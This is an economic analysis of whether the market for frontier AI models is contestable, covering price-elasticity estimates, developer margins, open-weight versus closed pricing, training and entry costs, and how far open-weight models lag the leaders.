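Zhang and colleagues estimated *λ* at 0.69 by comparing versions sold on OpenRouter, holding capability, speed and other features fixed. This implies an elasticity of about 0.7 for the median version, which is inconsistent with the pricing equation unless customers who stay after a price rise cut their use considerably. They think the estimate is too low because expensive versions probably have advantages that benchmarks miss, which keep customers from leaving and make them look less sensitive to price than they are.

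They then estimated *λ* from other evidence. When the list price of a closed version did change, they tracked its share for sixteen weeks, allowing for only about 12 percent of customers reconsidering their choice in any week. This gave 0.87, with a range of 0.36 to 1.49. They also inferred *λ* from an assumed margin of 73 percent, which gave 1.39 if developers price each version separately and 1.87 if they price all their versions jointly. The rate at which list prices rise with capability suggested 1.62 to 2.05. Overall, their estimates of *λ* range from 0.69 to about 2.

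The table shows the margin these values would imply. It sets *ε* to zero and uses Zhang and colleagues' shares, 1.6 percent for a single version and 27 percent for a leading developer.

| Source of *λ* | *λ* | Margin, version priced alone | Margin, developer with 27% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison across versions | 0.69 | none possible | none possible |
| Changes in list prices | 0.87 | none possible | none possible |
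| Assumed 73% margin, version priced alone | 1.39 | 73% | 99% |
| Changes in list prices, top of range | 1.49 | 68% | 92% |
| Assumed 73% margin, all versions together | 1.87 | 54% | 73% |
| Slope of prices on capability, top of range | 2.05 | 50% | 67% |

The central estimates from customer behaviour can't be used to calculate a margin. The values that can are either at the edge of the statistical range or derived from prices and margins, and using the latter to estimate the margin would be circular.

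Zhang and colleagues estimated the 73 percent margin from 43 open-weight models, not from observed margins at closed developers. The developer and at least two outside hosts were selling each model at the same time. The developer typically charged 3.7 times as much as the cheapest host, which implies a 73 percent margin if the cheapest host's price is close to cost. The median implied margin was 83 percent for Alibaba, 66 percent for Mistral and only 10 percent for DeepSeek.

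### Why other elasticity estimates do not help

Demirer and colleagues compared hosts of the same open-weight model to avoid the problem of hidden quality, relating each host's daily tokens to its price. The elasticity was 0.55 without controls for differences between models, 1.08 when hosts were compared only with others selling the same model, and 1.11 with controls for each host's permanent traits and each model's daily popularity.

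Taken literally, an elasticity of 1.11 would give hosts a margin of 90 percent, which is hard to believe when some of them have twenty rivals selling the same model. Daily data would mostly miss customers who take weeks to switch, so the elasticity may be too low. It could also be too high, because some of the measured response comes from OpenRouter's software, which chooses a host, partly by price, for customers who don't choose one themselves. The method cannot be applied to closed models, because their sellers nearly always charge the same price.

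The lowest estimate of price elasticity comes from *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study by staff of OpenRouter and Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenRouter. The study plotted the tokens each model served against the average price customers paid, including discounts for cached input. A model with a 10 percent lower price had only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more use, an elasticity of 0.05 to 0.07. The study concluded that demand is relatively insensitive to price and that closed developers keep pricing power for important work.

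The plot compares models of very different quality. Claude Sonnet 4 cost about $1.94 per million tokens and served more tokens than Gemini 2.0 Flash, which cost about $0.15. Many customers therefore think Sonnet is worth more, but the margin depends on how many would leave if Anthropic doubled its price, which the plot doesn't show.

| Study | What the researchers compared | Elasticity | Main problem |
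|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Versions of similar measured capability | About 0.7 | Hidden quality makes customers look insensitive to price |
| Demirer and colleagues | Hosts of the same open-weight model | 1.11 | Daily responses only, and partly the router's |
| Aubakirova and colleagues | All models, whatever their quality | 0.05 to 0.07 | Expensive models are also better models |

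Zhang and colleagues' estimate is the closest to what the formula requires, because it concerns a developer's own version. A developer could get a much better estimate by charging randomly chosen customers different prices for several months, but none has published results from such an experiment.

### Open-weight prices as a guide to cost

Since any firm can host an open-weight model, competition should push its price towards the cost of serving it. If a closed model with the same benchmark score costs the same to serve, the price difference is a measure of the closed developer's margin.

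Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models in 2025 were about 87 percent cheaper than closed ones with the same score, and 85 to 91 percent cheaper depending on what else they held fixed. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, found that OpenRouter's customers paid an average of $1.86 per million tokens for closed models and $0.23 for open-weight ones in summer 2025. If serving costs are equal, an 87 percent price gap means that closed models have a margin of at least 87 percent.

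Comparing a closed model's price with that of an open-weight model with the same score probably overstates the closed model's margin, since the closed model may be larger and cost more to run. Comparing sellers of the same model, as Zhang and colleagues did to get their 73 percent, avoids that problem but has others. Demirer and colleagues found that prices for one open-weight model varied widely between hosts, and that faster hosts charged more. Some hosts may also shorten the context window or run the model at lower numerical precision. The cheapest host may therefore be selling a worse service, or it may be selling at a loss to attract customers.

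Open-weight models are also no longer always cheap. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) compares the R1 release with that of Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI launched in July 2026 at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cost $5 and $30. Because Kimi K3 used many tokens, however, running the Artificial Analysis test suite on it cost $2,437, only 29 percent less than on GPT-5.6 Sol. The same tests cost $712 on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and $640 on Grok 4.5, a closed one. At least for these models, open weights did not reliably mean lower costs.

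Moonshot announced Kimi K3 before it released the weights, so at launch no other host could undercut its price. It soon had to pause new subscriptions because it lacked the computing power to meet demand, and a seller that can't meet demand has no reason to cut its price to cost.

### The savings customers did not take

Most customers did not move quickly to open-weight models in 2025, as they should have in a contestable market if those models were so much cheaper. Nagle and Yue found that open-weight models accounted for about 21 percent of OpenRouter's tokens and 4 percent of its revenue between May and September. Demirer and colleagues described the token share as consistently below 30 percent, but their chart shows it rising from 25 percent in January to 45 percent in August and falling back to 25 percent by December. Aubakirova and colleagues put it at about a third late in the year.

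Nagle and Yue estimated how much customers could have saved by switching from closed to open-weight models. For each of 14 weeks in the summer of 2025, they checked whether each closed model on OpenRouter had an open-weight alternative that was cheaper and scored better on a benchmark. For example, Qwen 3 235B beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on tests of science and coding and cost $0.18 per million tokens, compared with $2.00. Where such an alternative existed, they calculated what spending would have been if all the closed model's tokens had gone to it. Across four benchmarks and three ways of choosing the replacement, spending fell by between 57 and 80 percent, with a median of 70.6 percent. Applying the median to an estimated $35.1 billion market for API access in 2025 gives $24.8 billion in unclaimed savings. Other assumptions about market size and the replacement model give $20.1 billion to $48.3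 billion.

The $24.8 billion estimate rests on data from OpenRouter, a platform that handled at most about one percent of the market. Nagle and Yue argue that this makes the estimate conservative, because OpenRouter's customers are unusually willing to try alternatives. But they multiplied the closed model's token count by the difference in price, which assumes that the replacement would need the same number of tokens. They also held prices fixed, although new customers could push up what hosts charge. Most of the $24.8 billion would be a transfer from developers to customers, so it is better read as a rough measure of the premium that closed developers collect than as waste.

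Nagle and Yue could not tell why customers pay that premium. One possibility is that public benchmarks miss many of the best models' improvements over their open-weight rivals, as Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* argues. That is an impression, but the demand estimates of Zhang and colleagues show how large the hidden advantage would have to be. They found that one standard deviation of capability raises the logarithm of a version's share relative to the alternatives by 2.74. An 87 percent price cut lowers the logarithm of the price by about 2.0, so an advantage of 2.0 × *λ* / 2.74 standard deviations would cancel it out. That is 0.5 if *λ* is 0.69 and 1.5 if *λ* is 2. The frontier advances by about one standard deviation a year, so the benchmarks would have to miss between six and eighteen months of progress. The lower end is plausible for work such as long programming tasks,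 but the upper end is harder to accept.

Customers may also distrust open-weight models. They may worry about privacy, support or legal exposure, and many of the best open-weight models come from China. Nagle and Yue found that open-weight models got 63 to 88 percent less use than closed ones with similar prices and scores, though some versions of the test were too imprecise to confirm a gap. Zhang and colleagues found no clear penalty for being open-weight, perhaps because they compared open-weight and closed versions from the same developer. If so, customers are avoiding particular developers rather than open weights, and the reason could be either distrust or lower quality.

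Switching costs are the weakest explanation for this gap because OpenRouter is built to make switching easy, though a customer would still have to test the new model on its own work. Taboga emphasises that closed developers also keep customers by bundling models with other products, but OpenRouter sells only access to models, so bundling can't explain much there. Bundling probably matters more for large companies that buy elsewhere.

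Nagle and Yue also estimated that if open-weight models had not existed, users of those models would have had to pay only $350 million to $1.23 billion more for closed models that were at least as good. Some closed models were therefore cheap too, and some customers paying high prices could have saved money by switching to another closed model. This suggests that they were paying for something benchmarks do not capture, or that they had not looked for a better deal.

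Whether a price premium reflects quality or trust matters for contestability. A premium for quality lasts only until an entrant builds something as good, but one for trust protects incumbents for longer because what an entrant spends on building a reputation is a sunk cost.

Asplund reports in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* that Chinese open-weight models grew from a small fraction of OpenRouter's use in March 2026 to more than half by July. OpenRouter's revenue per token fell by about 60 percent as customers moved to cheaper models. Distrust of Chinese developers evidently did not stop these customers for long, although a bank or hospital might still refuse to use their models.

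### Profits before and after training

Developers' finances offer a check on all this. The usual measure is gross margin, which is revenue minus the cost of serving customers, as a share of revenue. But it excludes developers' largest expense, the research and training that produced the model, which they have to pay for before they sell anything.

Suppose a developer has revenue of $10 billion in a year and spends $4 billion on serving customers, for a gross margin of 60 percent. It spent $7 billion on new models at the start of the year. If it writes them down by 33 percent a year, the rate used for ordinary software in the US national accounts, it deducts $2.3 billion and has $3.7 billion left. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a frontier version loses 96 percent of its value in a year. At that rate the developer deducts $6.7 billion and loses $0.7 billion before paying for sales staff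 or offices.

Zhang and colleagues compared revenue after the cost of serving customers with the loss in value of models for OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025, using reported figures collected by Epoch AI. At both companies, this revenue covered the loss if models lost value at the rate for software, but fell short at the faster rates they estimated. They also accounted for development spending that builds skills and data, which carry over to later models and lose value more slowly. The shortfall remained whatever share of the spending they put in this category.

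OpenAI pays for the computing its free users use, and Zhang and colleagues note that its shortfall may not hold if that cost is excluded. An accountant could treat the cost as part of serving customers or as marketing, and the gross margin would be quite different depending on the choice. A company-wide margin also averages API sales with subscriptions, so it can't show whether either is priced near cost.

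Nagle and Yue cite Epoch AI's estimates that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $10 billion in May 2025 to $12 billion in July, and assume that about a fifth came from API sales. Zhang and colleagues' growth rates imply that OpenAI's revenue was roughly tripling each year and Anthropic's was growing about 4.5-fold. Such fast growth makes a loss harder to interpret, because this year's revenue has to pay for models intended for a much larger market next year.

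A developer can have a large gross margin and still make no profit. Even in a contestable market, it may need a large margin to cover training costs. To show pricing power, a developer would have to earn more than a normal return after paying for its models, and keep doing so for years. The 2025 figures for OpenAI and Anthropic do not show that.

Losses don't show that the market is contestable either. In the earlier example, serving a million tokens costs $3 on average. If investors let the incumbent charge $2.50, an observer would see a low price and no excess profit, as in a contestable market. But an entrant with the same costs would lose 50 cents on every million tokens, so there is no threat of entry unless the entrant's investors will cover its losses too. If the incumbent's rivals have gone by the time the subsidy ends, it can raise its price as far as the cost of entry allows.

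Prices below average cost can also have innocent causes. A developer that has already committed to paying for computers is better off selling spare capacity cheaply than leaving it idle. Nagle and Yue think cheap open-weight models probably restrain closed developers' prices, but they could not rule out predatory pricing, which is selling at a loss to drive out rivals. A low price is better evidence of contestability when it covers the seller's full costs, including the cost of replacing its models.

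## What it costs to enter

Developers have to keep paying for new models to stay in business, and a newcomer has to pay for its first model before it can sell anything. Contestability depends less on the size of that initial cost than on how much of it the newcomer could recover if it left the market.

### The bill

People usually quote the cost of the final training run, which produces a model's parameters. Epoch AI estimates that the run for Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, cost $490 million and took 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg plots Epoch's estimates up to July 2026 and finds that the most expensive run costs about ten times as much as in 2023, when GPT-4 came out. The cost has therefore roughly doubled every year. In *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found that it grew two-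 to threefold a year over the eight years before, so recent growth is at the bottom of that range. They expected the largest runs to cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

These estimates count energy and only the part of the chips' working life that the run uses up. The full paper, *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), also prices the runs at cloud rental rates, which makes them about twice as expensive. Cottier's team think the rental figures are too high, because developers usually own their chips or rent them on private terms.

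A newcomer has to pay for more than the final training run, because it first has to work out what to train. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which about $500 million went on final runs. The rest paid for experiments, basic research and synthetic data, which is training material generated by models. Epoch AI found that final runs were also a minority of research computing spending at MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller developers in China that disclosed their costs before listing their shares in January 2026.

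Developers also have costs beyond computing. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025: $4.1 billion on computing to develop models, $2.7 billion on serving customers, and $2.9 billion on everything else, including staff, data and sales. OpenAI's costs that year were $34 billion against revenue of $13.07 billion, according to reported accounts summarised in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Close to half of the $34 billion went to Microsoft.

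The 2026 figures are much larger. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) in October, ahead of selling shares to the public. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that compute and infrastructure took 55 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, and Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that its computing bill is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of computing for 2026. Much of this spending serves existing customers, whom a newcomer doesn't have, but a newcomer would still need about $4 billion before its first sale to match the research computing Anthropic used in 2025.

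### What an entrant could get back

Computers are the largest cost of entry and the easiest to recover. Epoch AI notes that SpaceX built large data centres and then began renting some of the capacity to Anthropic and Google. A developer that gave up would also have many possible buyers for its computers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, and the five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half. The big cloud companies are still buying, and *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) projects that they will invest $770 billion in 2026. The resale price would be lowest if the developer failed because demand for AI had slumped, since its rivals would be selling at the same time.

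A developer that rents can leave the risk with the owner. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for a data centre, and either side can end the deal on 90 days' notice, according to Your AI Reference (2026), a website relaying CNBC's reading of SpaceX's prospectus. Leaving would cost Anthropic at most about $3.75 billion, the payments due over the notice period. Its long-term commitments total $518 billion according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026), and roughly $800 billion according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). A developer that signs long-term contracts turns a recoverable cost into a sunk one, unless it can pass the capacity on to someone else.

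The money spent on a training run buys only a model, which is worth little once overtaken. Zhang and colleagues found that after a release puts a developer ahead, its lead shrinks by about 40 to 50 percent a year. Data, methods and experience last longer, but a firm that leaves the market can recover some of their value only by selling itself or its technology.

| Cost | Recent figure | What a firm gets back if it leaves |
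|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres it owns | Cloud companies write servers off over five to six years | Much of the price, by resale or rental |
| Computing rented at short notice | $1.25 billion a month (Anthropic from SpaceX) | Nothing for past months, but payments stop after 90 days |
| Long-term computing contracts | $518 billion to about $800 billion (Anthropic) | Only what another user will pay for the capacity |
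| Final training run | $490 million (Grok 4) | Almost nothing once rivals have overtaken the model |
| Experiments and failed runs | About $4.5 billion (OpenAI, 2024) | Know-how, if someone buys the firm |
| Staff, data and winning customers | Part of $2.9 billion (Anthropic, 2025) | Little, though salaries stop |

### How quickly a model must pay for itself

Zhang and colleagues calculated how much a version must earn to repay its development cost, *C*. They start from its revenue a month after launch, expressed as a yearly rate, *R*. The version won't earn *R* in its first year, because its market share shrinks as rivals release newer models, although the growth of the whole market makes up for some of the loss. Adding up revenue week by week, and discounting it at 10 percent a year, gives a lifetime total of *M* × *R*. *M* is therefore the number of years of first-month revenue that the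 version is worth. If *m* is the margin, the version pays for itself when

*m* × *M* × *R* ≥ *C*

*M* is 0.40 if the market doesn't grow and 1.20 if it grows as fast as OpenRouter's revenue did. For each value, the table gives the run-rate a version needs, as a multiple of *C*, at three margins: the 40 percent gross margin reported for Anthropic in 2025, Zhang and colleagues' illustrative 60 percent, and the 73 percent they inferred from open-weight prices.

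| Yearly growth of market revenue | *M* | 40% margin | 60% margin | 73% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 6.3 × *C* | 4.2 × *C* | 3.4 × *C* |
| 2.7-fold | 0.53 | 4.7 × *C* | 3.1 × *C* | 2.6 × *C* |
| 4.5-fold | 0.65 | 3.8 × *C* | 2.6 × *C* | 2.1 × *C* |
| 12-fold | 1.20 | 2.1 × *C* | 1.4 × *C* | 1.1 × *C* |

The two middle rows roughly match the growth rates of OpenAI and Anthropic, so at a 60 percent margin the run-rate has to be 2.6 to 3.1 times *C*. The required run-rate may be higher. When Zhang and colleagues divided developers' reported revenue among their model versions, the median version earned the equivalent of only 0.41 years at its first-month rate, which is close to the no-growth case.

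A model that cost as much to train as Grok 4 would need a run-rate of $1.3 billion to $1.5 billion within a month of launch, more than a tenth of OpenAI's annualised revenue in July 2025. That covers only the final training run. If the version's revenue also had to cover the experiments behind it, *C* could be several times larger.

The same condition sets a ceiling on what incumbents can charge. *R* is the price *p* times the yearly rate of token sales *Q*, and the margin is (*p* − *c*) / *p*, so an entrant breaks even when

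*p* = *c* + *C* / (*Q* × *M*)

This is the earlier formula for hit-and-run entry, with the training cost as the sunk cost and *M* as the time the entrant has before its rivals respond. If an entrant with Grok 4's training cost expects to sell 200 trillion tokens a year and *M* is 0.6, incumbents can charge up to about $4 per million tokens above the cost of serving without making entry worthwhile. If the entrant expects to sell 1,000 trillion, they can add only about 80 cents.

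A hit-and-run entrant at the frontier would also have to undercut the incumbents. Suppose they charge $10 per million tokens, which cost $4 to serve. At $8, the entrant earns $4 per million tokens instead of $6, so it must sell 50% more tokens to recover the same training cost. In Baumol's theory, it could leave without loss when the incumbents responded, but here it has already spent the money on training. Even without a price cut, it faces new competition because rivals release new models every few weeks.

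Zhang and colleagues point out that developers release several versions from one pretrained base and carry what they learn into the next, so a firm that stays in the market can recover its investment over years instead of from a single version. This explains why developers keep investing, but it doesn't help a raider, which by definition leaves. At the frontier, then, the threat of entry comes from firms that can afford to stay.

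### Room for only one?

Such high entry costs may leave the market with a single seller. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, argued that the most capable models tend towards natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two. Training is expensive but answering one more request costs very little, so the average cost falls as sales grow. One model can also serve many industries with small adjustments, which spreads the cost further. The first firm to succeed secures scarce engineers, data and chips, and latecomers must pay more for them. They expected strong competition among less advanced models, which are cheaper to build.

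The cost side of this argument is fairly sound. Two firms that each spent what Anthropic spent in 2025, $4.1 billion on developing models and $2.7 billion on serving customers, would spend $13.6 billion together. One firm with both sets of customers would spend $9.5 billion, or 30 percent less. The saving would be larger if serving customers cost next to nothing.

However, no monopoly has appeared. Vipra and Korinek described OpenAI as the clear leader in mid-2023. In the quarter ending in May 2026, the last for which Zhang and colleagues could use OpenRouter data for this purpose, three developers each had more than 5 percent of paid revenue. Anthropic lost ground to OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026, according to Mowshowitz, but increased its revenue by 45 percent in three months.

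This is consistent with Vipra and Korinek, who allowed for a small number of leading producers. A natural monopoly also takes time to form, since the weaker firms have to run out of money first. Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion, so it is in no danger of running out. While investors provide this much money and revenue multiplies every year, several firms can each pay for development that one could have done for all of them.

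Even if growth makes room for several firms, it may never make room for many. In the price formula above, a larger *Q* lowers the ceiling on what incumbents can charge, as long as *C* stays the same. The economist John Sutton's 1991 book *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* explains why *C* may change as the market grows.

### When rivals raise the price of entry

Sutton distinguished sunk costs that technology determines, such as the price of a plant of efficient size, from endogenous sunk costs, which firms choose in order to outdo each other. His evidence came mostly from food and drink companies, whose endogenous cost was advertising, but spending on research to improve a product works the same way.

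In a standard model of competition among *N* identical firms (Cournot's), each earns *V* / *N*² before sunk costs, where *V* is the market's total sales. Firms enter until that just covers the sunk cost *S*, so

*N* = √(*V* / *S*)

If *S* is fixed at $1 billion, a $9 billion market supports three firms and a $36 billion market supports six. But if customers care a lot about quality, *S* can grow with the market. A better product wins more revenue in a bigger market, so each firm spends more on improving its own, and its rivals have to keep up. If *S* is always a ninth of the market, it is $1 billion in the smaller market and $4 billion in the larger one, and both support only three firms.

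AI development meets the main condition for a quality race, since customers on OpenRouter respond strongly to capability. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as claiming that its business will lose to rivals unless its models learn to speed up its own research, which is what a firm in such a race would expect. OpenAI's computing bill has also grown about as fast as its revenue, though part of that bill is the cost of serving more customers, which weakens the evidence. The cost of the most expensive training run has only doubled each year while OpenAI's revenue has roughly tripled, but final runs are a small part of development spending, and spending on experiments may be growing faster.

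On balance, Sutton's account fits 2026 better than natural monopoly does. It predicts a few leaders who compete hard and spend heavily on the next model, as Anthropic did in 2025, when it spent $4.1 billion on developing models, more than twice its gross profit. Such a market can look very competitive without being contestable, because competition keeps raising the cost of entry. If development spending levelled off while sales kept growing, we should expect more firms to reach the frontier.

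### Data, customers and chips

Lack of data may be an obstacle to entry, as well as lack of money. Vipra and Korinek thought that privately held data favoured the big technology companies, which control most of the text, video and search records that people generate online. Abbott and Marar reply in *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* that data is simply a capital cost. Developers can license it, collect it from the web or generate it, and those with good prospects can raise the money. By November 2024, seventeen laboratories had models that beat GPT-4, which had been far ahead a little over a year earlier.

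Abbott and Marar give good evidence against the claim that only the largest companies have enough data. But they count an entry cost as a barrier only if it harms consumers more than the regulation meant to remove it would. That is a sensible test for antitrust policy, but contestability depends on whether an entrant can get its money back, and it can rarely resell data it has licensed and trained on. Synthetic data doesn't remove the cost either, since generating it takes computing power.

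Winning customers is a different obstacle, and catching up with a model evidently doesn't overcome it. According to the same article, ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, both built on OpenAI's models, still had 73.9 percent of the chatbot market in December 2025, more than a year after those seventeen laboratories had passed GPT-4.

*Old Moats for New Models*, by Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, argues that patents and secrecy won't keep competitors out for long, but that incumbents control complementary assets, the things a firm needs to profit from an innovation. The paper lists six: computing, model-serving systems, safety and governance procedures, benchmarks, non-public data, and user feedback. It predicts that newcomers will end up building applications on the incumbents' models, much as developers build apps for smartphones.

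This was partly wrong. xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot all entered as model developers, and independent organisations now run many of the benchmarks. Companies that own computing capacity rent it even to their rivals, although some cloud companies take a stake in the developer as part of the deal. Azoulay and colleagues thought the best hope for open models was one "rogue" giant, probably Meta, but Chinese developers now supply many of the best. User feedback and distribution remain the most convincing items on the list, because a company can't get them quickly with money alone.

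Chips are a barrier mainly for those same Chinese developers. A US rule that took effect on November 19 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, November 2026). Such data centres outside China had let Chinese developers use Nvidia chips without importing them. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026) cites unnamed sources who say that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely. Model versions lose value so fast that a developer on that schedule would have little worth selling for months at a time. The rule is too new to show any effect, but it could weaken the entrants that have recently taken the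 most usage from the incumbents.

### What makes entry cheaper

Newcomers can learn from earlier developers' research. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and anyone could use it. A newcomer that knew exactly which experiments had worked could skip the rest and pay for little more than the final training run, perhaps a tenth of what OpenAI spent in 2024.

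In practice, the saving from copying other firms is smaller. Vipra and Korinek noted that OpenAI and Google had stopped publishing the size and design of their best models by 2023. Epoch AI observes that MiniMax and Z.ai (Zhipu) still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, although they have had years of other firms' work to copy. The leaders can also copy whatever a smaller rival publishes.

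Open weights and distillation save more. For example, the makers of Alpaca, an early open model, trained it on a closed model's answers. But both methods work only after someone else has paid to train the original model, so they bring an entrant close to the frontier, though still behind the leaders. This lag is costly because customers leave old versions quickly.

Imitation is cheaper, but it also puts the entrant in a more crowded part of the market. Suppose it cuts the cost of a model like Grok 4 from $490 million to $49 million. At a 60 percent margin, the entrant would need a revenue run-rate of only about $125 million to $155 million. But it would compete with hosts that sell similar open-weight models near cost. At a 10 percent margin, the median that Zhang and colleagues inferred for DeepSeek, it would need $750 million to $925 million. The tenfold cut in model cost would then reduce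 the revenue it needs by only about 40 percent.

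## How close new entrants come to the leaders

Open weights and distillation can bring a newcomer close to the frontier cheaply. Researchers measure the remaining distance as a score gap or a time lag. The score gap is the difference between the leader's and the entrant's benchmark scores on a given day. The time lag is how long ago a leader first reached the entrant's current score. Most published figures compare open-weight models with closed ones, because most entrants release their weights.

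### Points and days

Raschka (2026), *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, reports both the score gap and the time lag between open-weight and closed models, on a scale that Artificial Analysis keeps constant over time. On December 3, 2026, the best closed model on public sale was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, with 368 points. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 337, a gap of 31 points. Claude Fable 5.1 had been the first closed model to reach 337, 93 days earlier, so the lag was about three months. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, had 323 points, which put it 45 points and 177 days (about six months) behind.

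The lag depends on which end date is used. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) notes that Moonshot began selling the model through its own API on October 23, 52 days after the release of Fable 5.1. Moonshot published the weights on November 4, when the lag was 64 days. The lag has grown by a day every day since then and will keep growing until a better open-weight model appears.

The score gap moves in jumps because it widens whenever a leader releases something better. On the day of its API launch, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on a separate Artificial Analysis index, ahead of Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, all at 53, and three points behind Claude Opus 5.5. Six weeks later it trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points on that index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Unless Artificial Analysis revised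 the index in between, the gap roughly quadrupled without any change to Kimi K3.1 Pro.

The jumps also make the lag less precise than it looks. If a new release takes the leader from 100 points to 120, entrants that score 101 and 119 ninety days later both have a lag of 90 days. Something like this probably made Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from July 2024, look closer to the leader than it was. Raschka puts it 71 days behind, which counts back to OpenAI's release of GPT-4o that May. But when the research firm SemiAnalysis averaged scores on four benchmarks, it found that open models caught up with GPT-4o only in December 2024, with DeepSeek V3, a lag of seven months.

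### Is the lag shrinking?

On December 3, 2026, Raschka measured a 93-day lag between open-weight models and the frontier. In *Prediction*, Dborin had used the lag on the Artificial Analysis index to forecast that an open-weight model would reach the frontier that day.

The longer series show no steady decline in the gap. Raschka's lags at release range from two to six months, with no clear trend. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It first estimated that open-weight models trailed on this index by an average of three months, or about seven points. It later estimated that they had trailed by four months, or eight points, since January 2026. According to *How far behind are open models?*, a study of 17 benchmarks, the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1.

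Cybersecurity is the one area where the lag behind the leaders has clearly shortened. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) put it at six to ten months for most of 2025 and four to seven months in July 2026. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) judged that the lag had stayed about the same since July. Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well on three new simulated networks as an Anthropic model from June, though neither model completed the hardest network. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) bases its estimate on Z.ai's GLM-5.3.

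| Source | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General index, on the day the weights came out | 71 days (Llama 3.1 405B, 2024), 130 (DeepSeek-R1, 2025), 95 (Kimi K3, 2026), 64 (Kimi K3.1 Pro, 2026), 175 (Ergo, 2026) |
| Epoch AI | General index, average | 3 months, then 4 months since January 2026 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 17 benchmarks | 4 to 6 months on public tests, 8 to 10 on private ones |
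| AISI | Cybersecurity | 6 to 10 months in 2025, 4 to 7 in July 2026 |
| Barry | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months in October 2026 |

Epoch AI's average lag of four months looks short. Epoch AI compares the eight-point gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Raschka's method also gives longer lags when applied to the scores Epoch AI published with the estimate. Z.ai's GLM-5.1 scored 149.9 in April 2026, just below the 150.0 that GPT-5 had scored the previous August, so its lag was at least eight months. For Kimi K2.6, released the same month as GLM-5.1, the lag was at least five months. Epoch AI may count near-ties as ties, which would be reasonable given the uncertainty. With two more points, GLM-5.1's lag could have been as short as four and a half months, and the margin of error on its score is wider than two points.

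Interconnects describes open models as being in perpetual catch-up, because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. A constant lag of several months fits that description, and how much it hurts an entrant depends on how long models keep their customers. Counting from a month after launch, a frontier version's revenue share halves in twelve weeks and, as Zhang and colleagues found, is down by three quarters after twenty. An entrant three months behind is therefore matching a model that has already lost about 40 percent of its share, and Ergo is matching one that has lost about three quarters.

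The averages hide large differences between uses. In programming, a frontier version's share halves in nine weeks, but in role-play it takes seven months, and in translation Zhang and colleagues found no decline. Demirer and colleagues found that much less capable models dominate role-play and translation. An entrant six months behind can compete on equal terms for that work, but in programming most customers will have already switched to newer models.

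### Equal scores, unequal models

A developer can raise a model's benchmark score without making the model better by training it to the benchmark, which Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) compare to coaching a student for the SAT in *We tried to automate Epoch*. The 17-benchmark study offers some evidence that this makes open-weight models look better than they are. Their lag was about four months longer on private tests, whose questions developers can't see, than on public ones. The private tests may also have measured harder skills, so training to the benchmark may not explain the whole difference.

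Distillation could have a similar effect. In February 2026 Anthropic accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect some 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied that such data went into Kimi K3, and no court has ruled on the matter. Taboga explains why a distilled model might match its teacher on tests and still do worse on long jobs. If the copy departs from what the teacher would have done with probability *ε* at each step, the chance of at least one departure in *T* steps is

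1 − (1 − *ε*)^*T*

If a model trained to imitate another has an independent 1 percent chance of departing from it at each step, the chance of at least one departure is about 10 percent in a ten-step task and 63 percent in a hundred-step task. A model that has only imitated good answers has had no practice at recovering from its own mistakes, so one departure can spoil the rest of the task. Developers also hide or summarise their models' reasoning, which leaves less to copy. Taboga thinks the evidence is too recent to show how well distillation works.

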